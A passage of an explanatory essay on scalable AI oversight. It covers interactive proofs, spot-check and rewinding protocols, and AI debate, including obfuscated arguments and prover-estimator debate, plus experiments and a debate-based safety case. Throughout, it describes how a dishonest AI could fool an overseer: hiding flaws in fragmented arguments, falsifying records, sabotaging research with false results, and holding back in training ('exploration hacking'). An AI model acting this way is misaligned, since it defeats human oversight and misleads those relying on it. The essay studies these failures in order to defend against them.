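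The 2008 protocol treats a computation as a circuit arranged in layers. A sum-check turns a claim about the values in one layer into a claim about the layer before it, and this repeats until the claim concerns only the input, which the overseer can check directly. Suppose a computation performs a trillion operations in 1,000 layers on an input of a million bits. Apart from logarithmic factors, the overseer's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but not with the number of operations. A short program must be able to describe the circuit, since the overseer can't read a trillion gates.

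But these proofs cover only computations that the system can carry out. For example, they can confirm that a system correctly ran a long simulation of a plan. They can't prove that no permitted list exists among 600 actions if the only way to find out is a search that nobody can finish.

A system may also be able to work out an answer that it can't prove. Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) showed, under assumptions similar to those behind their result on finding solutions, that for some problems in NP, proving interactively that the answer is "yes" is harder than deciding that it is.

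A system that can always tell quickly and correctly whether a permitted list exists may still be unable to prove that none does. If a list exists, the system can construct one by striking out one action at a time. If none exists, the sum-check requires the system to calculate sums in which x₁ is 4, which its yes-or-no answers don't directly provide. Calculating these sums is a counting problem, which theorists believe to be much harder than deciding whether a list exists. Nobody knows an interactive proof for claims that no list exists in which the prover needs only the yes-or-no answers. A machine that can answer every question in PSPACE doesn't have this problem, because it can also compute its own messages in Shamir's protocol.

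An overseer who rejects every claim that comes without a proof will therefore sometimes reject true ones. This is safer than accepting unproven claims on trust, but it may discard much of the correct information the system could provide.

### When the rule depends on a person's judgement

In all of these protocols, the overseer can write the rule down. Suppose instead that nobody can say in general which sets of actions are acceptable, but an expert can judge any particular set. We can treat the expert as an oracle that answers each question with 1 or 0. The overseer and the system can both ask it questions, but neither can see how it reaches its answers. We assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that its answers are right by definition.

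The sum-check fails here at the last step, where the overseer has to put 4, 3 and 2 into the original polynomial. The expert can judge the set that contains actions 1 and 3, but there is no set in which x₁ is 4. A standard method extends the expert's answers to a polynomial, but calculating its value at such a point generally takes the answers for all eight sets, or 2⁶⁰ answers for 60 actions. The protocol needs a formula because the overseer has to evaluate the rule at points that don't correspond to any real question.

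A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser showed in 1988, before Shamir's theorem, that interactive proofs can fail when the parties have access to an oracle.

To see why, suppose the system claims that the expert would reject all 2⁶⁰ sets, and the overseer has time to ask about 1,000 of them. If the claim is true, an honest system must be able to convince the overseer. Suppose instead that the expert would accept exactly one set, chosen at random. A dishonest system can then send the same messages an honest system would send if the claim were true. The overseer would notice only if it asked about that one set. The probability of this is below one in a quadrillion, so the overseer will almost always accept the false claim. A computer with little memory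 could still settle the question by asking about each set in turn, so the problem belongs to PSPACE even with the oracle.

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, writing for AISI's alignment team in 2025, argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle. The oracle can stand for human judgement, a database such as the web, or an AI model whose workings nobody understands. A guarantee that depends on having a formula for the oracle may not apply in any of these cases.

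The claim about 2⁶⁰ sets also requires more judgements than any system could obtain. But a general method of proof is impossible even for computations that put only, say, a million questions to the oracle. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle answers each new question with the equivalent of a coin toss. A *succinct argument* is a proof that takes much less work to check than the computation takes to run, and it has to be sound only against provers with realistic computing power. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no succinct argument can cover all computations that query a random oracle, even if the verifier can question the prover.

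Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty to computations whose output depends on every answer. For example, suppose a program reports whether the number of "yes" answers to a thousand questions is odd. Changing any one answer changes the output. An overseer that has asked 999 of the questions still has only an even chance of guessing the output, so it has to ask all thousand.

The impossibility result does not rule out methods that restrict either the computation or the oracle. Barbara and colleagues point out that succinct proofs exist for some other kinds of oracle. Another option is to add a second system that argues against the first. Chen and colleagues keep a single system and restrict what it has to prove.

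### Spot checks on a fixed record

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-*robust* if its output stays the same even when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change the computation's later queries, but only falsified answers count toward ε, not the resulting changes in queries.

Suppose a computation puts a million questions to the expert and tolerates 1% of wrong answers. The simplest protocol to describe has five steps.

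1. The system runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It condenses the record into a short code, using a *hash tree*. A hash function turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The system hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting strings in pairs, and so on until one string is left. It sends this string to the overseer.
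3. It gives a succinct argument that some record matches the string, and that the computation asks the recorded questions and reaches the claimed output if the recorded answers are right. Joe Kilian showed how to construct such arguments in 1992.
4. The overseer picks entries at random, and the system reveals them together with the hashes that tie them to the string. A record of a million entries requires about 20 hashes per entry.
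5. The overseer puts the same questions to the expert and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than 1% of the recorded answers must be wrong, because the computation would otherwise have produced the right output. With q random checks, the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most 0.99 to the power q, which falls below 5% at 299 checks. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, or 200 in this case, which leaves about a 13% chance of missing a false claim. The overseer can reduce this by repeating the protocol.

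The arithmetic is the same as for clean tests of a whole system. Those tests show only that the system's failure rate is probably low, but here, if the computation is robust, a low rate of wrong answers guarantees that the output is right.

The system has to commit to its record before the overseer chooses what to check. Otherwise it could wait for the 299 questions, answer those correctly, and falsify the rest.

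The protocol assumes that an honest system can consult the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle represents an expert whose time the overseer wants to save, the system will have to predict most of the answers. If one in a thousand of its predictions is wrong, the output is still right, because the computation tolerates ten times as many errors. But 299 checks will find at least one wrong answer about 26% of the time, and the overseer will then reject a true claim. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to be equally sure.

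### What the overseer saves

Chen and colleagues prove four versions of their result. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions in the computation, and D is the number of steps in its longest chain. The letter d is the number of levels of questions, where questions on one level may depend on answers from earlier levels. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the length of the questions and the chance of error.

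| Computation | Sound against | Overseer's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Any prover | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Robust, d levels of questions | Any prover | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
| Robust, questions in any order | Provers with realistic computing power | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Provers with realistic computing power | n | 1 |

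The third row is the five-step protocol. The first two rows don't use hash functions, so they hold even against a prover that could break any cryptography. They rely on a kind of interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record and can reject any record that differs in many places from every valid one. The overseer doesn't have the record, so it has to ask the system for those entries. It then needs a second proof that the system derived the questions correctly. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest system could give inconsistent answers at different levels, so the system first has to send a checksum for each level.

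Without hash functions, the overseer saves much less computing time. With a million questions, a chain of 100 steps and ε = 1%, the term εℓD is a million, as large as the number of questions. The overseer can lower ε to 0.01%, because a computation that tolerates 1% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%. Both εℓD and 1/ε are then 10,000, but the overseer has to ask the expert about 10,000 questions instead of about 100.

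The last row requires the oracle's answers to follow a polynomial of limited degree, but it doesn't require a robust computation. The system fixes two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, so that G(7) encodes the seventh question and F(7) its answer. The overseer draws a random point u, has the system reveal G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the answer to G(u). If any recorded answer is false, F differs from the correct polynomial. As in the sum-check, the two can agree at only a small share of the points, so one question is almost certain to expose the error.

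A database can serve as this kind of oracle, because a computer can extend its entries to a polynomial. But a random u almost never corresponds to a real question, so an expert would have nothing to judge. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. The result doesn't yet help an overseer who relies on human judgement.

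### Rewinding the system

The hash tree keeps the system from changing its record. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same effect without cryptography, because an overseer who runs an AI model on their own machine can save the model's state and restore it later. The overseer saves the state once the system has computed its record, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Each answer can depend only on the saved state and a single question, so the system can't adapt one answer to the others.

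This guarantee also holds against provers with unlimited computing power. After the overseer reads the description of the computation once, its running time grows roughly with the lengths of the input and the output and with 1/ε, and it queries the oracle about 1/ε times. The honest system's work is proportional to the size of the computation. But the method fails if the system can store information it can read later anywhere that the overseer doesn't also restore.

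Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions now that AI systems are finding new attacks. They cite two results, which they describe as still under review: the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, and an October 2026 preprint that builds on it to speed up the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which many digital signatures rely. Neither is a practical attack on hash functions, but rewinding doesn't need cryptographic assumptions.

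They tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on many random selections of pixels from one image and reported whether a majority supported a given digit. The computations used from 256 to about 67 million oracle queries, but the overseer typically made only 74 to 80, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. At the largest size, checking took 12% as long as computing the answer directly, while producing the proof took the system about 60 times as long.

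The experiment shows that the protocol works on a computation chosen to suit it. The test used only images whose smallest computation tolerated at least 12.5% of answers being wrong. Guan and colleagues also note that the overseer could have estimated the majority without any proof, by sampling about as many selections. The protocol is useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or the computation processes the answers further, but the experiment included neither case.

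### A contract with one decisive clause

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle stands for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgement wouldn't mean much. The assumption is reasonable for something like an opinion survey, but it doesn't fit their own opening example, in which an AI system drafts a long legal contract and the overseer needs to know that every passage is correct.

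Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses, and the expert would approve all of them except one that makes the client liable for unlimited damages. The right verdict is "unacceptable". If the system falsifies the answer about that clause, the verdict becomes "acceptable", so getting just 0.1% of the answers wrong can change the verdict. If the overseer checks 299 different clauses at random, it has a 29.9% chance of finding the bad one. For a 95% chance, it has to check 950.

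Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose five experts judge each clause. The record now has 5,000 answers, and the system has to falsify three of them to change the verdict on the bad clause. To find at least one of these with 95% probability, the overseer would need to check about 3,160 answers, over three times as many as asking one expert about every clause. This redundancy protects against occasional mistakes by the experts, but it doesn't reduce the amount of checking. Adding more experts doesn't help, because the record grows as fast as the number of answers the system has to falsify.

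The overseer could ask a different question, such as whether at least 95% of the clauses are acceptable. If the true share is 99%, the system would have to falsify more than 4% of the judgements to change the answer. But the client would still be liable for unlimited damages.

Other tasks have the same problem. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. The correct answer may depend on a single email. In its agenda, AISI discusses a similar stability condition in another protocol and expects most practical computations to have at least one step where a mistake can ruin the result, such as the step that restates the problem before anyone gathers evidence. In the theory of computation, error correction can turn some fragile computations into stable ones. AISI lists as an open problem whether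 anything similar works for arguments in ordinary language.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the overseer knows which computation it wants to check. To check the contract, it might ask about each clause and combine the answers. But two clauses can be harmless separately and ruinous together, like a forbidden pair of actions. If the overseer only asks about single clauses, the proof can be sound and the verdict still wrong. A thousand clauses make 499,500 pairs, and if one pair is bad, 299 random checks of pairs have a 0.06% chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when the overseer can't describe how to do it.

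If somebody pointed out the bad clause, confirming it would take only one question. The system that drafted the contract may have a reason not to point it out, but a second system could be rewarded for finding it.

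## Debate between two AI systems

*Debate* is an oversight method that rewards one AI system for exposing flaws in another's claims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems, which researchers often call Alice and Bob, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one wins. Whatever one system gains, the other loses. Developers would train both systems on many debates, hoping that telling the truth is the best strategy.

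For the 1,000-clause contract, Alice claims that every clause is acceptable, and Bob names one that isn't. The expert reads that clause and decides the debate with one judgement instead of 950 random checks. If two clauses are ruinous only together, Bob can name the pair.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Each extra turn lets a debate settle harder questions. If only Alice speaks, she can give the judge a certificate, which is enough for any problem in NP. If Bob may reply, they can also settle whether there is a list of emergency measures that has, for every possible day, at least one measure that works that day. Alice names a list, Bob tries to name a day on which every measure on it fails, and the judge checks that day. If both play their best, Alice wins exactly when such a list exists, so two turns are enough for problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

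Debate with a polynomial number of turns can decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses repeated halving, which the Tower of Hanoi can illustrate. The shortest plan for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves, and adding one step in which nothing moves makes 1,048,576, or 2²⁰. Alice claims that her program moves the whole stack to the target peg in that many steps without an illegal move, and Bob disputes this.

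1. Alice states where all 20 disks are after step 524,288. (In a correct solution, the largest disk has just reached the target peg and the other 19 are on the spare peg.)
2. Bob chooses the half of the plan that he says contains a mistake.
3. Alice states the positions at the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, from 1,048,576 steps to 524,288 and so on, until a single step remains after 20 rounds. If the program makes an illegal move at step 700,000, Bob first chooses the second half, then the first half of that, and continues until only that step remains. The judge looks at the positions before and after it and sees a larger disk on top of a smaller one.

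Alice can lie about a position to hide the illegal move, but then the program can't get from one stated position to the next in the given number of steps. At least one half is therefore always false, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until a single step is left. If Alice's original claim is true and she reports every position correctly, both halves are true in every round, so Bob can't win.

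The judge reads about 400 disk positions and checks one move. With 64 disks, the plan is far too long to check move by move, but the debate takes only 64 rounds. More generally, a program with S bits of memory can pass through at most 2^S states before repeating one, so S rounds are enough. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE in this setting, for the same reason that interactive proofs can't.

This argument still works if the program consults an expert. If the last disputed step is a question to the expert, the judge asks the expert that question. Unlike the sum-check protocol, the argument doesn't need a formula for the expert's answers, so the result relativises.

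### Honest systems with limited time

The 2018 result assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice falsely claims that no list of 200 actions from a set of 600 is permitted. Bob can win by naming a permitted list, but finding one might take 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ steps. If Bob doesn't have enough computing power to find one, Alice wins even though her claim is false.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest system to win using little more computation than the task takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The table gives the paper's bounds without constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to the human judge. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

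| What the systems dispute | Honest system's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computation with memory S | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Any computation, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| The same, if people's answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
| A plan that Alice supplies, with cross-examination | T | l log T | Constant |
| The same, if people's answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

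The halving argument in the first row saves the judge little time if the computation uses a lot of memory, because the judge has to read a full description of the memory in every round.

*Cross-examination*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, avoids this. Alice writes out all T steps at once, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. The judge may also question separate copies of each system that can't communicate. Developers can isolate copies of a language model by removing the earlier messages from their input. Copies that don't know what the others said will find it hard to keep their lies consistent. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length that can be checked in exponential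 time.

The fourth row is closest to the overseer's situation. Alice proposes a plan and argues that it will work, in enough detail that people could check the whole argument in T steps if they had the time. Bob names a faulty step, and a person judges only that step. In the running example, the plan is a list of 20 actions, Bob names a forbidden pair on it, and the judge does one look-up instead of 150.

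In this version, Alice's time limit starts once she has the plan. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how long she takes to find it, and she may use any method to do so. Bob's job is also easier than in the example with 600 actions, since he only has to check a given plan, not search for one.

During training, the judge asks real people the disputed question, while Alice and Bob only predict what people would answer. Once the system is in use, nobody consults people, and the developers accept Alice's output unless Bob objects.

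### When people give different answers

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each judgement as a randomly chosen person's answer. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and some people will see a clear flaw where others don't.

For each such question, Alice states the probability of a "yes", say 3/4. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which gives a random number that neither system can control alone. They record "yes" if it is at most 3/4 and "no" otherwise, then continue with the next step. Bob can stop the debate at any point by disputing a probability. The judge then puts that question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 3/4.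 If Bob never objects, the final recorded answer stands.

Alice could try to cheat by shifting every probability slightly. Each shift might be too small for Bob to prove, but a million of them could change the result. To rule this out, the theorem requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if we change the probability of a "yes" to each question by at most δ, the probability that the whole computation outputs "yes" must change by less than Kδ.

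K depends on how the computation combines the answers. Suppose it picks one of 1,000 people at random and outputs that person's answer. Changing everyone's probability by 0.1 percentage points changes the output's probability by at most 0.1 points, so K is about 1. Now suppose it outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If each answer goes from being certain to having a 0.1% chance of flipping, the output is wrong about 43% of the time. K is about 1,000 here.

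### How many judgements is "constant"?

For computations with a fixed K, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. It is still very large. The 2023 protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect

192 · d² · log 100

answers to the disputed question. The proof uses natural logarithms, so for K = 1 this is about 19.9 million answers. If each answer takes a minute, that is about 166 years of full-time work.

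The number is so large because the judge has to detect very small differences. For K = 1, Alice loses if the measured share of "yes" answers differs from the stated probability by 1/600 or more, so the judge may have to tell 75% from 75.2%. The judge could instead run the computation without debate, which takes at most one answer per step. The debate therefore saves human effort only if the computation needs more than about 20 million answers.

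Even then, the theorem guarantees the right verdict only 60% of the time. The judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, but reaching 95% takes about 65 debates, with up to 1.3 billion answers in total.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the same constants. They add that a Lean version of the proof uses different constants, which readers should trust if they are unsure. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes the Lean version, which proves the protocol correct but measures time only by counting questions to the oracle. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, shows that the Lean protocol has a built-in random draw, so Alice and Bob don't have to produce one together.

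Replacing the proof's probability bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, also cuts the published number of answers to a sixth, or 3.3 million, without changing the protocol or its guarantee. The number still grows as K² whatever the constants, because measuring a probability to within 1/K takes on the order of K² answers.

This factor matters for the contract, which is also the opening example in the 2023 paper. The contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 clauses are. Suppose everyone would approve every clause. If we lower each approval rate to 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 answers are approvals falls to 37%. K is again about 1,000, so the judge would need about 20 trillion answers, while reading the whole contract takes only 1,000. It is better to have a fixed panel vote on the clause that Bob names. If opinion on each clause is clear enough to make the panel's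 verdict predictable, we can treat its answers as fixed and use the version without K.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge has to read from the input and the debate. Suppose a circuit of logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number and the values of the gate and its two inputs. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for a million gates.

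They prove that debates in which the judge reads on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, cover exactly PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short piece of advice for each input length. To cover all of this class, Alice also writes out the judge's check, and Bob points to an error in it. Their conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum if every bit of the input matters. If the judge's check needs a circuit of n² gates, their method takes 43 queries, which is still very few. All but three of these read the bits of the number Bob gives to locate the error. The number of human judgements is constant in the 2023 theorems because reading that number isn't counted as a judgement. For a human judge, the factor K² is a much bigger problem than the logarithm.

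### What Alice and Bob need to be able to do

All the versions with limited debaters require an argument that people could have checked in full. A capable system may give correct answers that it can't support with such an argument. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate without example translations. It may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact argument that the translation is right.

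The systems must also be able to predict people's answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether approximate predictions would be enough.

Bob must also be about as capable as Alice. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a later protocol, asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and similar computing power. He thinks a flaw should be hard to hide if Alice and Bob are copies of the same or similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is stronger or very different, he expects some of Alice's arguments to defeat Bob.

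Chen and colleagues object that debate needs one of the systems to be truthful, which may be unrealistic. The theorems don't quite assume this. They show that some honest strategy wins more often than it loses, so training systems to win gives them an incentive to be honest. But this applies only to debates that meet the theorems' conditions, and in an ordinary debate, refuting a lie may be harder than telling one. The systems may also fail to learn the honest strategy in training.

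### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest system can split a false claim into many smaller claims, so that both systems know that one of these claims is false but neither can tell which.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example that they credit to Barnes. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and one AI system, Alice, claims that it is prime. Both Alice and the other system, Bob, can use a quick test to find that the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't identify it without knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies, and no known method can factor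 such a number in a reasonable time. If Bob guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten again. Reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, and Bob has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly in each.

If the number were prime, an honest Alice could make the same argument, and Bob would also fail to find a flaw. A judge who treats all such arguments alike will therefore either accept false ones or reject true ones. The quick test would settle this case, but many questions have no such test.

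Obfuscation also arose unintentionally in Barnes's experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare the problem to reviewing a large program written as a single function. The program probably contains bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

The 2023 protocols avoid the problem because Bob can repeat every step of the computation in the time allowed. Alice can't use the argument about factors, since completing it would mean trying around 10³⁰⁰ numbers. However, Alice must be able to spell out every argument in full. For a large change to a program, that means fully documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

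### Letting Bob be unsure

In *prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, Alice is the prover and breaks the claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, assuming we know whether the earlier ones are. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim.

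Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. In the last round, Bob's probability is compared with the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, his probabilities for the smaller claims are checked for consistency with the probability he gave for the claim they support.

In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can give the first range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the first range contains none, he can give the second an 8/9 chance of containing none, and so on down to zero for the tenth if the first nine contain none. Bob is then certain that the number isn't prime, but admits that he doesn't know which range contains a factor.

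Suppose a person could settle the claim about the first range directly, and Alice says that 90% is too low. If the range contains no factor, Alice gains 0.1. If it contains one, Alice loses 0.9. Nine gains of 0.1 cancel one loss of 0.9, so Alice gains nothing on average without knowing more than Bob. But if the number is prime and Alice knows it, Alice gains 0.1 from Bob's doubt every time.

The points at stake grow each round, by a factor of 80 if ε is 10% and ρ is 1/2 (notation explained below). Bob might lie for several rounds and make an honest Alice lose points, but Bob's estimates must eventually agree with the truth or with the person's verdict. When those estimates change, Alice gains more than she has lost.

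Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. If Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob responds to it as well as possible, Alice's best strategy gives the right answer to more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions. This fraction is 96% if ε is 1%, but only 60% if ε is 10%.

Under this guarantee, an honest Alice is only certain to earn an average of about 1/n per debate, where n is the length of the question in bits. For a question of 10,000 bits, that is about 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a weak signal for training.

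Bob may also need a lot of computing time. The proof allows him to consult Alice's strategy a number of times proportional to 2^(2q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. For ten claims, this factor is about a million. The theorem sets q at around c(8/ε)^c for an argument of n^c steps. If c is 2, ε is 10% and the unstated constant is 1, then q is 12,800, and 2^(2q) has more than 7,700 digits. This factor counts as a constant in the theorem because it doesn't depend on n. AISI expects that the exponential-time algorithm in the proof is necessary in general, and is looking for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time one. A trained Bob might do well enough in practice with much less computation, but the theorem doesn't show this.

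### Arguments that survive small doubts

Bob can also defeat a true argument by being slightly unsure about every part of it. If a claim depends on ten smaller claims all being true, and Bob gives each a 95% chance, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Prover-estimator debate therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only for arguments that are *(ε, ρ)-stable*, meaning that changing each smaller claim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's probability by less than ρε.

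With ε = 5% and ρ = 1/2, the main claim's probability must change by less than 2.5 percentage points for an argument to pass. The argument with ten claims fails by a wide margin. An argument that needs only two of three independent pieces of evidence to be right passes, because if each piece has a 95% chance of being right, at least two are right 99.3% of the time.

Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. If no stable argument exists, Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may also lose.

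In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof where every step must be right. The condition also excludes the contract, where every clause must be acceptable, and the check that a list of actions breaks none of the 150 rules.

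Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked whether the result should matter more, since it protects the judge from false arguments. Barnes replied that a judge could always get this protection by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had posed in 2020 was how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she doesn't think the new protocol solves her original examples. Irving agreed with her first comment. As the example of the number with two prime factors shows, Bob's uncertainty stops Alice from benefiting from the false argument, but it doesn't give an honest Alice a way to win with a true argument that is long and fragile.

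Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice can make an argument stable if enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If all three pieces of evidence rely on one measurement that is wrong 5% of the time, at least two of them can be wrong 5% of the time, instead of the 0.7% expected if they were independent. Independence matters for safety as well as stability, because a judge who wrongly assumes it will trust the conclusion too much. AISI wants to know how to test for independence in engineering, mathematics and science.

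The theorems also assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows about any unstable steps in the argument, which AISI considers unrealistic for a debate in ordinary language.

### Experiments with people and language models

Early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge who lacks information. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories in front of judges who could read only the short quotations the debaters showed them. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker language models acting as judges 76%, up from 60% and 48% without debate.

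These tasks suit debate because a single quotation can settle a question. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Judges also did clearly better with debate than alone on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

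In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people with strong mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it after hearing from either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. Accuracy was 10% higher overall with debate. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, whose beliefs were more likely to mislead them.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and the system it oversees, and fitted curves that predict the overseer's chance of winning from the general ability of both. They measured ability using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91% of the available points. They then calculated how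 well a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system, could oversee a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | Predicted success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best, but it would still fail almost half the time, and the predicted success rates are lower for larger gaps. These figures come from fitted curves and simple games, so they are a better guide to how oversight might change with the gap than to how often it would fail in real use.

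None of these experiments was a strong test for obfuscated arguments. In the discussion of the 2025 protocol, Irving said that follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so few people had studied it in detail. Barnes would like experiments with well-trained judges who study each question closely. She would also test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant amount. A debate that raises accuracy from 60% to 88% is a clear improvement but would be a poor basis for approving a high-stakes plan.

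### Using debate in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one based on debate for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The safety case depends on four claims.

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
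2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. Even under ideal conditions, prover-estimator debate allows wrong answers to a fraction of questions approaching 4ε, so the fourth claim is also necessary. That claim might hold for an agent that suggests experiments, since researchers can repeat an experiment, but it would not hold for an agent with the power to delete the company's backups, because one wrong answer could do permanent damage.

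The first claim can fail if the agent holds back during training. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that never gives its best arguments never learns to give them. AISI calls this *exploration hacking* and is looking for protocols that prevent it. One idea is to let a debater propose improvements to an answer that is correct but not the best possible.

The second claim also depends on the people who judge the last step. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who always rate pleasant-sounding claims as likely and unpleasant ones as unlikely. Alice chooses the smaller claims, so she could word them to exploit this bias. If Bob predicts the judges' biased answers, his probabilities may contradict one another, and if he doesn't, the judges will mark him wrong. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem.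 He explained that debate is a faster way to get the result of a much larger evaluation by people, so if their bias would make that evaluation unsafe, debate can be unsafe too. He was particularly concerned about using AI systems for safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

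## Checks that make mistakes

Debates and proof protocols reduce a hard question to a small check at the end, such as judging one clause of a contract. That check can go wrong because people get tired, software tests leave cases out, and AI judges have biases. A check that lets through only 1% of unacceptable behaviours may or may not be good enough, depending on how rare acceptable behaviours are.

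### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a system proposes many behaviours. Let p be the share of them that are truly acceptable, s the share of acceptable ones that pass the check, and f the share of unacceptable ones that pass. Out of N proposals, psN are acceptable and pass, while (1 − p)fN are unacceptable and pass anyway. The chance that an accepted behaviour is truly acceptable is therefore

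ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

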